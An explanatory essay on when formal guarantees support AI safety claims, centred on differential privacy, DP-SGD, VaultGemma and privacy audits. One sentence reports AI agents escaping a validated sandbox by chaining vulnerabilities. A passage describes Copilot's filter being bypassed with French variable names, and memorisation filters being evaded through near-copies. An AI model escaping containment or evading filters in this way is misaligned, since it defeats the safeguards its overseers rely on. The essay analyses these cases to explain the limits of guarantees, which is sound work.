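# Borrowed formal guarantees in AI safety claims, and when they carry weight

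## What is a formal guarantee, and what does it mean to borrow one?

Research on AI safety and model auditing often draws on three older fields in which people prove things about data and computer systems. Differential privacy is a mathematical theory of how much a published result can reveal about any one person whose data went into it. Cryptography is the study of how to keep communication secret and authentic when someone is trying to interfere. Formal verification is the practice of proving that a program or circuit behaves as its designers specified. AI researchers take definitions and theorems from these fields, apply them to a model or the software around it, and present the result as a guarantee.

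A *formal guarantee* is a proved statement that a mathematically described system has a stated property under stated conditions, called *premises*. Premises can concern the data, the attacker, the hardware, or the difficulty of some computational problem. For example, in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits and computed a certificate that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, can push the network's error rate on the test images above 35%. The property is the ceiling on errors, and the main premise is the limit on the attacker. Within that limit, the certificate covers every attack, including those not yet invented.

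Most papers also make a statement in ordinary language, for instance that a digit reader is robust to tampering. This is a *safety claim*, a statement about the real system that the paper uses its theorem to support. The certificate and the claim are different statements, and inferring the claim from the certificate can go wrong in many ways.

### Why AI researchers borrow from these fields

Dwork (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, describes cryptography before the modern era as "Propose. Break. Propose again." Someone designed an encryption scheme, someone else broke it, and the next design fixed that flaw but might have others. The only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had failed to break it. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, dates the change to 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what it would mean for an encryption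 scheme to keep a message private, built a scheme, and proved that it met the definition, assuming that a certain computational problem is hard.

A definition of this kind has to specify what counts as a successful attack and include a *threat model*, which states who the adversary is, what it can see and do, and how much computation it has. A theorem can then cover every adversary that fits the threat model. According to *Formalization of security* (2026), the typical aim is to show that every adversary with bounded resources has only a small probability of succeeding.

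Rogaway gives an example of how a definition can help expose a flawed scheme. Shortly after researchers defined authenticated encryption (encryption that also shows a message to be genuine), the US National Security Agency released its own scheme for the purpose. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and another group broke it about as fast. Rogaway explains that anyone who understood the definition could see that the scheme would not meet it.

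Privacy research went through a similar period. Dwork (2007), in *An Ad Omnia Approach to Defining and Achieving Private Data Analysis*, examined several compromises of published datasets and blamed ad hoc privacy conditions, which had too little argument behind them that meeting them would protect anyone's privacy. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* compares many such conditions to patches on earlier ones, and notes that they all fail when an attacker has unexpected background knowledge. Differential privacy avoids that particular problem because its definition assumes nothing about what the attacker already knows.

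A software test checks one input, whereas safety is a claim about every input and every number of steps, as Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*. Their example is a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from it by chaining together vulnerabilities that no test had covered. A proof can cover cases that tests miss, usually by using an invariant, which is a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad outcome. An engineer can establish each of these facts from the code, and together they show that the bad outcome can't occur, however long the program runs.

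Machine learning has had its own version of the cycle. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, traces a series of defences that each responded to particular attacks and were followed by new ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences, even though the designers had tried to test them against attacks tailored to each defence. A theorem is appealing because it might end this arms race, as Raghunathan and colleagues suggested their certificate could. But even when there is a proof, attackers look for whatever it left out.

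### The links between a theorem and a claim

A theorem supports a safety claim only if the formal property matches the harm the claim is about (*fit*), the real system meets the theorem's premises (*application*), and the numbers are good enough to matter (*strength*).

Fit tends to fail when someone translates an idea into symbols. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians and returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. Rechecking the proof will not help, because the problem is in the *specification*, the exact property that a proof establishes, as written in the formal language. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes the same problem in computer security. Engineers who want to stop attackers from running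 arbitrary code might block a list of dangerous system calls (requests from a program to the operating system), but an attacker can still run arbitrary code without making any of the blocked calls.

Application fails when the mathematical description leaves out something that matters in the world. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, recounts that on 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the system's model of the world did not account for. Nobody had proved that system correct, but Smith sees no reason to think that a proof would have exposed the problem. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and both rest on the same model of the world.

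Attackers can also violate a premise on purpose. Böhme reports on a study of two processor designs for isolating sensitive code, both with security proofs. The researchers identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and showed how to exploit each one.

Still, a guarantee can hold even when its premises don't match reality, depending on the direction of the mismatch. Cryptographers routinely assume an adversary more powerful than most real ones, such as one that can obtain the encryption of any text it chooses. Rogaway defends this practice largely on the ground that it works. It also makes logical sense, because a scheme that withstands the stronger adversary also withstands the weaker one. A mismatch is damaging when a real attacker can do something that the threat model excludes.

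Guarantees vary in strength. A ceiling of 35% errors is a real limit on what an attacker can do, but few banks would let a machine read cheques on that basis. Many cryptographic theorems give no number because they are asymptotic, which means that the adversary's advantage becomes negligible as some security parameter $n$, such as the length of a key, grows. An advantage is negligible if, for every constant $c$, it is below $1/n^c$ once $n is large enough. The theorem as stated doesn't specify how large $n$ must be, so it gives no figure for a key of any particular length. Rogaway and Mihir Bellare promoted an alternative, concrete security, which measures how well a given adversary does and leaves users to judge whether an advantage of, say, $2^{-40}$ is small enough. Rogaway adds that an experienced reader can generally extract a concrete bound from an asymptotic proof, so a missing number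 may be a fault in the presentation rather than the mathematics.

If any link fails, the theorem does not support the claim. *Security Protocols in a Nutshell* (2016) calls security proofs irrelevant and meaningless if the threat model misses what real adversaries can do, if the guarantee does not match the requirement, or if the assumptions are wrong. The claim may still be true. If there is good experimental evidence for it, the claim has to rest on that evidence.

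Fit and application can be hard to tell apart, though for a reader of the claim, noticing a gap matters more than labelling it. Researchers proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, keeps information confidential under a given policy. Four years later, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes to run code. One could call this a failure of fit, because the proved property left out timing, or a failure of application, because the description of the machine left out the processor behaviour that causes these differences. Böhme discusses the case as a failure of fit and returns to similar hardware gaps as failures of application.

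All of this assumes that the theorem is correct. Kang and Kim do not assume this, so their list of conditions for a safety proof to apply to a deployed system is longer. Two of their four conditions are close to fit and application: the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the model in the proof must correspond to the deployed system. The other two are that the proof-checking software accepts only valid proofs and that the axioms are consistent. They leave out strength because they treat safety as yes-or-no. Their caution about the theorem is reasonable, given that *Security Protocols in a Nutshell* describes a protocol that had a formal security proof but was later found to allow impersonation.

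### A worked example: the string filter

Suppose a company puts a filter between a chatbot and its users. The filter has a finite list of forbidden strings. It checks every position in a message for each string on the list, blocks the message if it finds a match, and otherwise lets it through. The company's engineers then prove that the filter blocks every message that contains a listed string.

The proof is short. If a listed string begins at some position in the message, the search will reach that string and position, because the list and the message are both finite, and it will find the match. The theorem covers all of the infinitely many possible messages.

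The company now announces that its filter blocks harmful messages. Let $C$ be the set of messages that contain a listed string, $B$ the set that the filter blocks, and $H$ the set of harmful messages. The engineers have proved that $C \subseteq B$, meaning that the filter blocks every message containing a listed string. The announcement claims that $H \subseteq B$. The company could close the gap by showing that $H \subseteq C$, meaning that every harmful message contains a listed string. Nobody has proved this, and it is false for any realistic list, since a misspelling or a translation is enough to take a harmful message out of $C$. The argument therefore fails on fit. It may still hold up on application and strength, since the deployed code may be exactly the code in the proof, and the theorem has no exceptions and no error rate.

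Small changes to the example would break the other links instead. If the chatbot can also send files, and files bypass the filter, the application link fails even for listed strings. If the filter saves time by inspecting only a random tenth of all messages, the engineers can prove only that it stops a listed string with probability 0.1, and the strength link fails.

The company could safely announce that no message containing a string on this list reaches users through this filter. The theorem fully supports that claim, provided the deployed filter runs as described. The claim is narrow but may well be worth having. If the list consists of the company's own passwords, for example, exact copies are a large part of what the company fears, although a chatbot could still spell a password backwards.

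In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a real filter much like this one to stop language models from reproducing passages of their training data. The filter checks whether the next token (a word or part of a word) would complete a sequence of a given length from the training data, and if so it forces a different choice. This rules out verbatim copies of that length, but the models still produced near-copies, with altered spacing, spelling errors, or "&" in place of "and". They also tested GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant with its own filter against matches with public code. Copilot stopped short of completing a well-known function from the video game Quake when given its original opening, but supplied the rest when the variable names were in French. So a system can meet a guarantee of "no verbatim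 copying" and still leak training data.

Ippolito and colleagues shrank the filter from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6 by storing only sequences that occur more than once in the training data. The smaller filter never misses a stored sequence, but its guarantee does not cover sequences that occur only once.

### Three ways to borrow

How much a paper has to establish for itself depends on what it has borrowed. The simplest case is applying a definition to an AI system for the definition's original purpose. Differentially private training, for example, limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model, so the harm it addresses is still a loss of privacy. Ippolito and colleagues called it the gold standard for models that provably do not memorise individual examples, but noted that in 2022 no leading large language model used it, because it made the models worse. A paper that uses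 the definition this way can rely on earlier arguments that it captures something worth calling privacy. The paper still has to show that its training procedure meets the premises and that its numerical bounds are strong enough. It should also check that a single training example is the right thing to protect.

Other papers use a *borrowed definition*, one made for one purpose, such as protecting privacy, and applied to another, such as preventing harmful output. The arguments that the definition fit its original purpose do not carry over, so somebody has to make new ones. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) are open about this in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They borrow the security game from cryptography, in which an adversary with listed powers, such as seeing the model or inserting text into its training data, tries to make the system fail.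 Failure means violating a condition $\phi$, which stands for "helpful and harmless". The game is precise, but $\phi$ is an assumption. Villa and colleagues say that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for complex general-purpose systems, so anyone who applies their theorems must supply a $\phi$ and argue that it matches the harm at issue. The formalism is still progress because it identifies this match as the unsettled question.

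Finally, a paper may borrow only the vocabulary. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe this in research on algorithmic fairness, where "disparate impact", a term from a complex legal doctrine, became a name for simple equations. They worry that this will mislead policymakers about how easy it is to build ethical aims into software. Words like "certified" and "provably safe" can mislead readers in the same way. A paper that uses them without a theorem or stated premises borrows only the source field's reputation.

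### Vacuous guarantees and formal decoration

A real theorem can also be a *vacuous guarantee*, one that excludes nothing of interest because its bound is trivial or its conditions are never met. Smith's example is a factoring program that, given a number $C$, must produce $A$ and $B$ such that $A \times B = C$. A program that always answers 1 and $C$ provably meets this specification. If the programmer adds that neither answer may be 1, the program can return $-1$ and $-C$. The theorem about the string filter remains true when the filter's list is empty, but the filter then blocks nothing. A proof that an attack succeeds with probability at most 1 is also vacuous, as is a theorem about the filter that applies only if no user ever misspells a word.

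*Formal decoration* is mathematics that could be deleted from a paper without weakening the support for any of the paper's safety claims. Lipton and Steinhardt treat the insertion of such theorems as one form of "mathiness", and Steinhardt offers a passage from his own earlier work as an example. Decoration need not be false or vacuous. Suppose the company with the string filter publishes a paper whose only safety claim is that the filter stops most harmful messages. The paper contains the theorem and an experiment in which the filter stopped 900 of 1,000 harmful messages that testers had written. The theorem is true and excludes an infinite set of messages, but it is decoration in this paper because all of the claim's support comes from the experiment.

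The same theorem would support the claim of a paper that promised only to block listed strings. Whether a theorem is decoration therefore depends on the claims around it, which checking the proof cannot settle. Calling a theorem decoration does not imply bad faith, since authors may include it because it guided their design or because they find it interesting. Decoration becomes a problem when readers count it as evidence for the safety claim.

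## What does differential privacy promise about a trained model?

A differential privacy guarantee limits how much any one piece of training data can influence the trained model. Two numbers, epsilon ($\epsilon$) and delta ($\delta$), specify the limit, and smaller values make it stricter. The *unit of protection* is what counts as one piece, which might be a single record, a stretch of text or everything that one person contributed.

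### The definition

Take an algorithm $M$ that makes some random choices, so that two runs on the same data can give different results. In machine learning, $M$ is usually the whole training process and its output is the finished model. Call two datasets $D$ and $D'$ *neighbours* if they are the same except for one record. $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

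$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

$S$ can be any outcome someone might fear, such as "the model completes this sentence with my phone number". The inequality limits how much more likely one record can make that outcome. With delta at zero, the record can multiply the probability by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, which is about 1.1 at epsilon 0.1, 7.4 at epsilon 2 and nearly 3,000 at epsilon 8. The probabilities come only from $M$'s random choices. The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbours, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the real data being typical.

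Delta is an allowance for outcomes that exceed the $e^{\epsilon}$ limit. To see why its size matters, consider Name and Shame, an algorithm discussed by Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, which picks one record at random and publishes it. With $n$ records, each has a $1/n$ chance of exposure, so the algorithm satisfies the definition with epsilon at zero and delta at $1/n$, even though it always exposes someone. Practitioners therefore usually set delta below $1/n$. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey of private synthetic data, give $1/n^{1.1}$ as an example. They consider epsilon values below ten reasonable and those below one strong.

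Papers also differ on what "except for one record" means. $D'$ may omit the record or replace it with another. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, a replacement guarantee is about twice as strong at the same epsilon, because a replacement is a removal plus an addition. Comparing two papers' epsilons makes little sense unless both papers use the same convention and protect the same unit.

### Randomised response

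The simplest differentially private algorithm comes from survey research. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many students have cheated in an exam. Each student flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the student flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

A student who cheated says "yes" with probability $1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4$, and a student who did not says "yes" with probability $1/4$. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from a student who cheated, and a "no" is three times as likely from one who did not. So $e^{\epsilon} = 3$, epsilon is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, and delta is zero.

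In *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, a lecture on guarantees in machine learning, Szyller (2026) notes that every participant has plausible deniability, but the aggregate statistics can still be recovered. If a fraction $p$ of the students cheated, the expected share of "yes" answers is $1/4 + p/2$. Any one student's answer may be due to the coin flips, but their effect averages out over a large class, so a researcher who hears "yes" from 35% of the students can estimate that 20% cheated.

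The method can achieve any epsilon with a biased coin. Keinan and colleagues give the general version, in which each person tells the truth with probability $e^{\epsilon}/(1+e^{\epsilon})$ and lies otherwise. At $\epsilon = \ln 3$ this probability is 3/4, as before. At $\epsilon = 8$ it is 99.97%, so a student who says "yes" has little plausible deniability.

### What epsilon means for an attacker

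The same expression limits how well an attacker who sees a trained model can tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Researchers call this attack *membership inference*, and its success can be harmful in itself. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a genomic dataset of people with a certain diagnosis, where knowing that someone is in the data reveals the diagnosis.

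Suppose the attacker starts out thinking that the record is as likely to be in the data as not. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) contains a short derivation from Bayes' rule. After seeing the model $\theta$, the attacker should believe that the record was in the data with probability

$$\frac{\Pr[M(D)=\theta]}{\Pr[M(D)=\theta] + \Pr[M(D')=\theta]},$$

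where $D$ contains the record and $D'$ does not. If delta is zero, the first probability is at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times the second, so the fraction is at most $e^{\epsilon}/(1+e^{\epsilon})$. For a nonzero delta, *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) gives a ceiling on accuracy of $(e^{\epsilon}+\delta)/(e^{\epsilon}+1)$, which is hardly different when delta is tiny.

An attacker may of course start from other odds. Seeing the model can then multiply those odds by at most $e^{\epsilon}$:

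| Epsilon | Largest factor on the odds | Highest certainty, starting from even odds | Highest certainty, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 75% |

Lowy and colleagues call the theoretical guarantees at epsilon 7 and above "essentially vacuous". That seems right for membership inference, where an attacker starting from even odds tries to tell whether a record was in the training data, but the same guarantee can be quite strong against an attacker trying to extract a long secret. Suppose a single training record contains a random nine-digit number, and an attacker who has the model gets one guess at it. If the record had been left out, the attacker would succeed one time in a billion. With the record included, the probability is at most $e^{\epsilon}$ in a billion, plus delta.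 At epsilon 8 and with a negligible delta, that is about three in a million. Szyller defends private methods even when the numbers are poor, arguing that "large quantifiable leakage is better than infinite leakage".

### Why the definition is dependable

The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows. Another algorithm from Keinan and colleagues takes a yes-or-no answer from each person and publishes only whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. An attacker who knows nothing about the individual answers learns nothing about any one of them, but an attacker who knows all but one can work out the last. This algorithm would satisfy a privacy definition that assumed an ignorant attacker, but it fails differential privacy at every finite epsilon (unless delta is large).

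Companies often use epsilons of 7 or more, and models trained that way have withstood the best known membership attacks. The strictness of the definition may explain why. Lowy and colleagues suggest that real attackers know much less than the definition allows for. They analyse an attacker who knows only that the training set is a random half of some larger group. For one simple mechanism and some groups, an epsilon of 7.5 limits this attacker to a success rate of about 52.5%, a limit that would normally require an epsilon of 0.1. The result shows how a large epsilon could be safe in practice, but not that any particular language model is safe. A developer who relies on it also gives up the guarantee against attackers with unexpected knowledge, which was a large part of the definition's appeal.

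*Post-processing*, which is anything done with the output without going back to the private data, cannot weaken the guarantee. For a trained model, the guarantee therefore holds for every prompt and for any later fine-tuning on other data. French variable names got past Copilot's filter, but rewording a prompt cannot get past differential privacy, because it limits what the model itself contains.

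Repeated use adds up predictably, a property called *composition*. If a hospital releases two analyses of the same patients, each with epsilon 1, the two together have an epsilon of at most 2. Simple addition is often too pessimistic, though. Ponomareva and colleagues give a sharper rule, under which $k$ uses of an $(\epsilon, \delta)$-private algorithm have a total epsilon of at most

$$\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}\,\epsilon + k\epsilon(e^{\epsilon}-1),$$

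at the price of a total delta of $k\delta + \delta'$, where the analyst chooses $\delta'$. For 10,000 uses at epsilon 0.01, addition gives a total of 100. The sharper rule gives about 6.3, with $\delta'$ at one in a million. Training a model takes thousands of steps, so results like this are what make a useful guarantee for it possible.

The guarantee also weakens for groups of records. If $k$ records belong together, for example because they all concern one person, the epsilon for the whole group is $k\epsilon$. Ten linked records at epsilon 2 have a joint epsilon of 20, and $e^{20}$ is about 485 million. Delta grows too. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) gives the bound as $ke^{(k-1)\epsilon}\delta$, which for the same ten records turns a delta of $10^{-10}$ into about 0.07. These are worst-case limits, and the real loss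 may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Private training, step by step

Developers usually train private models with DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent, which is the standard way to train neural networks. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for them, which indicates how to change the model's parameters so as to reduce its errors. It then changes the parameters slightly in that direction and repeats the process with a new batch. DP-SGD changes this as follows:

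1. **Sample a batch.** Each example enters the batch independently with the same small probability $q$.
2. **Clip each gradient.** The algorithm computes a separate gradient for every example and shortens any that are longer than a fixed length $C$. If $C$ is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size. After this, adding or removing one example can shift the sum of the gradients by at most $C$.
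3. **Add noise.** The algorithm adds up the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate. It divides the result by the expected batch size and uses it to update the model.
4. **Account for the total loss.** After $T$ steps, software combines the privacy losses of all the steps into one epsilon for a chosen delta.

The final epsilon depends on $q$, $\sigma$, $T$ and delta. As Zhao and colleagues point out, it doesn't depend on $C$, because the noise grows in proportion to $C$. The accounting covers the whole sequence of updates, so the guarantee holds even if the developer publishes every intermediate version of the model.

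Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, for 100,000 steps, with an average batch of about 518,000 text sequences and a $\sigma$ of 0.61 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). The noise in each coordinate was therefore smaller than the largest shift that a single sequence could cause, but much of the protection comes from sampling the batches at random. The 13 trillion tokens of training data would fill roughly 13 billion sequences, so a given sequence had about a 1-in-25,000 chance of entering any one batch, and an attacker can't tell which batches it entered.

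Using a large batch improves the model's quality. The algorithm adds the same amount of noise however many gradients it sums, so the noise matters less in a larger sum. Large batches take a lot of computation, as does computing every gradient separately. The guarantee also assumes that the code does what the analysis describes. Researchers run *privacy audits*, experiments that measure actual leakage, partly to catch code that does not.

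### The unit of protection

DP-SGD protects the unit whose gradient it clips. Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy, and its guarantee is $\epsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ per sequence of 1,024 tokens. That delta is roughly one over the number of sequences, which is about the largest value the usual convention allows. A sequence may not match any unit a person would recognise, because Google's software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also repeated some documents up to seven times, and identical sequences count as separate units under the guarantee. For a passage that occurs in seven sequences, the group rule gives an epsilon of 14.

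Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain the guarantee informally in the blog post that announced the model. If information about a fact occurs in only one sequence, they write, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". This is a fair summary for surprising facts. With an epsilon of 2, and ignoring the tiny delta, an answer that the model would give one time in 1,000 without the sequence can come up at most about seven times in 1,000 with it. The summary is too generous for a yes-or-no question, where the same epsilon would allow a 50% chance of "yes" to rise to 93%. Sinha and McKenna also say that the model can generally supply a fact if many sequences contain information about it, and that protecting users rather than single sequences would be better wherever data maps clearly onto users.

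Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google also tested the model for memorisation. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact matches, and no near matches that differed by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model they compared, all trained without differential privacy, had memorised a detectable amount.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi then ran a similar test on text they expected to be harder to protect. They had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they used about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of the continuations exactly. Llama 3.2 1B, a non-private model of similar size, reproduced 10.7%, and the larger Gemma 2 2B reproduced 10.9%. In one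 case VaultGemma produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of characters. It is hard to see how the model could have done that without training on the string.

The two results are compatible with each other and with the theorem. Google sampled its passages uniformly, which mostly picks text that is rare in the data, while Diwan and colleagues chose text with many copies. A reader who saw only Google's test might conclude that VaultGemma has memorised nothing, which the theorem does not guarantee.

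Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page describes differential privacy as a way "to prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples". This is close to the theorem if "examples" means individual sequences, although the theorem limits leakage rather than preventing it. The page also says the model "helps ensure privacy compliance". That claim is harder to connect to the guarantee, because privacy law is about people, and one person's information may appear in many sequences.

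Private training also made the model worse. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, against 40% for the non-private Gemma 3 1B. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how factual the models' longer answers were on science topics, with averages of 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe. Still, private training is likely to hurt trivia scores in particular, because it suppresses facts that appear in only a few places in the training data.

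Zhao and colleagues chose one problem, together with its reference answer, as the unit of protection when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems that they treated as confidential. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If the algorithm clipped the gradient of each answer separately, removing one problem would remove all of its answers and could shift the sum by several times $C$. The researchers instead combined the answers to each problem into one gradient and clipped that. The resulting guarantee has an epsilon of 8 for a single problem, and under the group rule it is weaker for someone who contributed several.

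Their guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning can create "a false sense of security", because the original model may already have memorised personal information from its pretraining data. The results within that scope are encouraging, since the private model kept 85% of the improvement that non-private training achieved on the MATH benchmark. Raising the noise to the level needed for epsilon 1, a much stronger guarantee, lowered performance on that task by at most 1.2 percentage points.

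### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy compares the results of an analysis with and without someone's data, so it does not protect against conclusions that would follow either way. A standard example is a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes may then raise his premium, so the study has harmed him. But the study would have reached the same conclusion without his data, so even a perfectly private study could harm him this way. Similarly, a language model may learn from millions of writers how dialect relates to home region, and then guess where a new user grew up. No choice of epsilon that leaves the model useful will stop it from learning such patterns.

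The guarantee also leaves out information that recurs across many units, and this omission matters more because that information can include real secrets. Protecting users rather than sequences helps when each secret belongs to one user, as with a personal search history. It helps less when many users share a secret. Ponomareva and colleagues give the examples of several family members discussing one relative's illness and many employees pasting the same confidential document into a chatbot. They add that user-level protection usually applies to each account, so someone with two accounts in a system with an epsilon of 1 per account has an epsilon of 2.

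*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) argues that the difficulty lies in language itself, which "does not have a universal unit for sensitive information". The paper discusses protecting prompts with software that adds noise to a user's text before sending it to a model. If the unit is a whole conversation, the noise needed to protect it makes the text useless. If the unit is a word, the rest of the prompt often reveals the secret. For example, if a tool replaced the name of a drug with that of a similar drug, an observer could still guess the illness.

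The argument applies less well to training data. DP-SGD adds noise to gradients that combine many people's text, so a large unit is harder to protect but still feasible, and someone training on customer messages can reasonably choose the customer as the unit. Finding the right boundary is still a problem. Ponomareva and colleagues discuss a proposal to make each secret its own unit, so that the model would be nearly the same whether or not that secret appeared anywhere in the data. They consider this unrealistic for now because software would first have to recognise what counts as a secret and where it begins and ends.

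## How can a reported privacy guarantee turn out to be false?

A reported epsilon can be wrong either because the software departs from the algorithm in the proof or because the proof leaves out something the software does.

Researchers can sometimes catch a false privacy guarantee by experiment. A proof gives an upper limit on epsilon. In a privacy audit, researchers attack the algorithm and use their success rate to calculate a lower limit, because the attack would not work so often if epsilon were smaller. If the lower limit is above the proved upper limit, then (barring very bad luck) the proof is wrong, the code is wrong, or the proof is about a different algorithm from the one in the code.

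### From an attack to a lower bound

The auditor picks a dataset and one extra record, called a *canary*, and trains many models with the canary and many without it. For each model, the auditor guesses whether the canary was in the training data. Auditors commonly measure the model's loss on the canary (how badly the model does on it) and guess "in" if the loss is below some threshold.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the canary for which the auditor guesses "in". The false positive rate (FPR) is the same share for models trained without it. "The auditor guesses 'in'" is an outcome like any other, so the definition of differential privacy applies to it and gives $\text{TPR} \le e^{\epsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$. Rearranging,

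$$\epsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and guesses "in" for 300 of the first group and 50 of the second. The ratio of the two rates is 6, and $\ln 6$ is about 1.8. Some of the difference could be luck, so auditors use Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard way to find which true rates are consistent with a count. With 95% confidence, the true positive rate is at least 27% and the false positive rate is at most 6.5%, which gives a lower bound on epsilon of about 1.4. This refutes a claimed epsilon of 1 but is compatible with a claimed epsilon of 2.

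With only 20 models of each kind and the same success rates, the intervals are so wide that the audit establishes nothing. Even with 1,000 of each, an auditor who never guessed wrong could show only that epsilon is at least about 5.6, so an audit of that size could never refute a claimed epsilon of 8.

### The refutation of Backpropagation Clipping

In 2022, Timothy Stevens and colleagues published Backpropagation Clipping, a private training method. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient directly, whereas this method limits the gradient by clipping the inputs to each layer and the error signals that flow back through it. It reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a claimed epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of $10^{-5}$. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited the method in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, where they described its result as 30 times better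 than the state of the art.

Their canary was an image from the MNIST test set with the wrong label and a checkerboard pattern drawn in one corner. They tried 25 images to find one that was easy to detect, and used further models to choose the loss threshold. They then discarded all of those models so that these choices could not bias the result.

The audit itself used 100,000 models trained with the canary and 100,000 trained without it. The auditors guessed "in" for 4,922 of the models that had the canary and 174 of those that did not. If epsilon had really been 0.21, a false positive rate of 174 in 100,000 would have allowed a true positive rate of only about 216 in 100,000. Allowing for chance at a confidence level of $1 - 10^{-10}$, the TPR was at least 4.491% and the FPR at most 0.274%, so

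$$\epsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.04491 - 0.00001}{0.00274} > 2.79.$$

A reported privacy guarantee can be false because of a mistake in the code. In one case, a test found a privacy loss 13 times the value Stevens and colleagues had claimed. Their software averaged the training loss over a batch of 4,096 examples, so it divided each example's error signal by 4,096 before clipping it. One example could therefore still shift the batch's gradient by the full clipping limit. The software calculated the noise as if the division came after the clipping, which underestimated the largest possible shift by a factor of 4,096, and so it added only 1/4,096 of the noise needed. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began correcting the noise, which makes the models considerably less accurate.

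Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes. They suggest checking that a batch's gradient is never longer than the batch size times the largest shift one example can cause. The faulty code failed this simple check. A much smaller audit would also have worked, since 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, were enough to reject the claimed epsilon with 99% confidence.

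### Shuffled data with the wrong epsilon

A reported epsilon can also be wrong when the code does what its developers intended. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that examples enter each batch independently (*Poisson sampling*). Most deep-learning software instead shuffles the dataset and splits it into fixed-size batches. This is faster because fetching random records from a huge dataset is slow and modern hardware works best with equal-sized batches. Nobody has a tight guarantee for shuffling, so developers commonly shuffle the data and report the epsilon for Poisson sampling.

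Poisson sampling and shuffling leave an attacker with different amounts of uncertainty. Over one pass's worth of small Poisson batches, a given record has about a 37% chance of never being used, whereas shuffling uses every record exactly once per pass.

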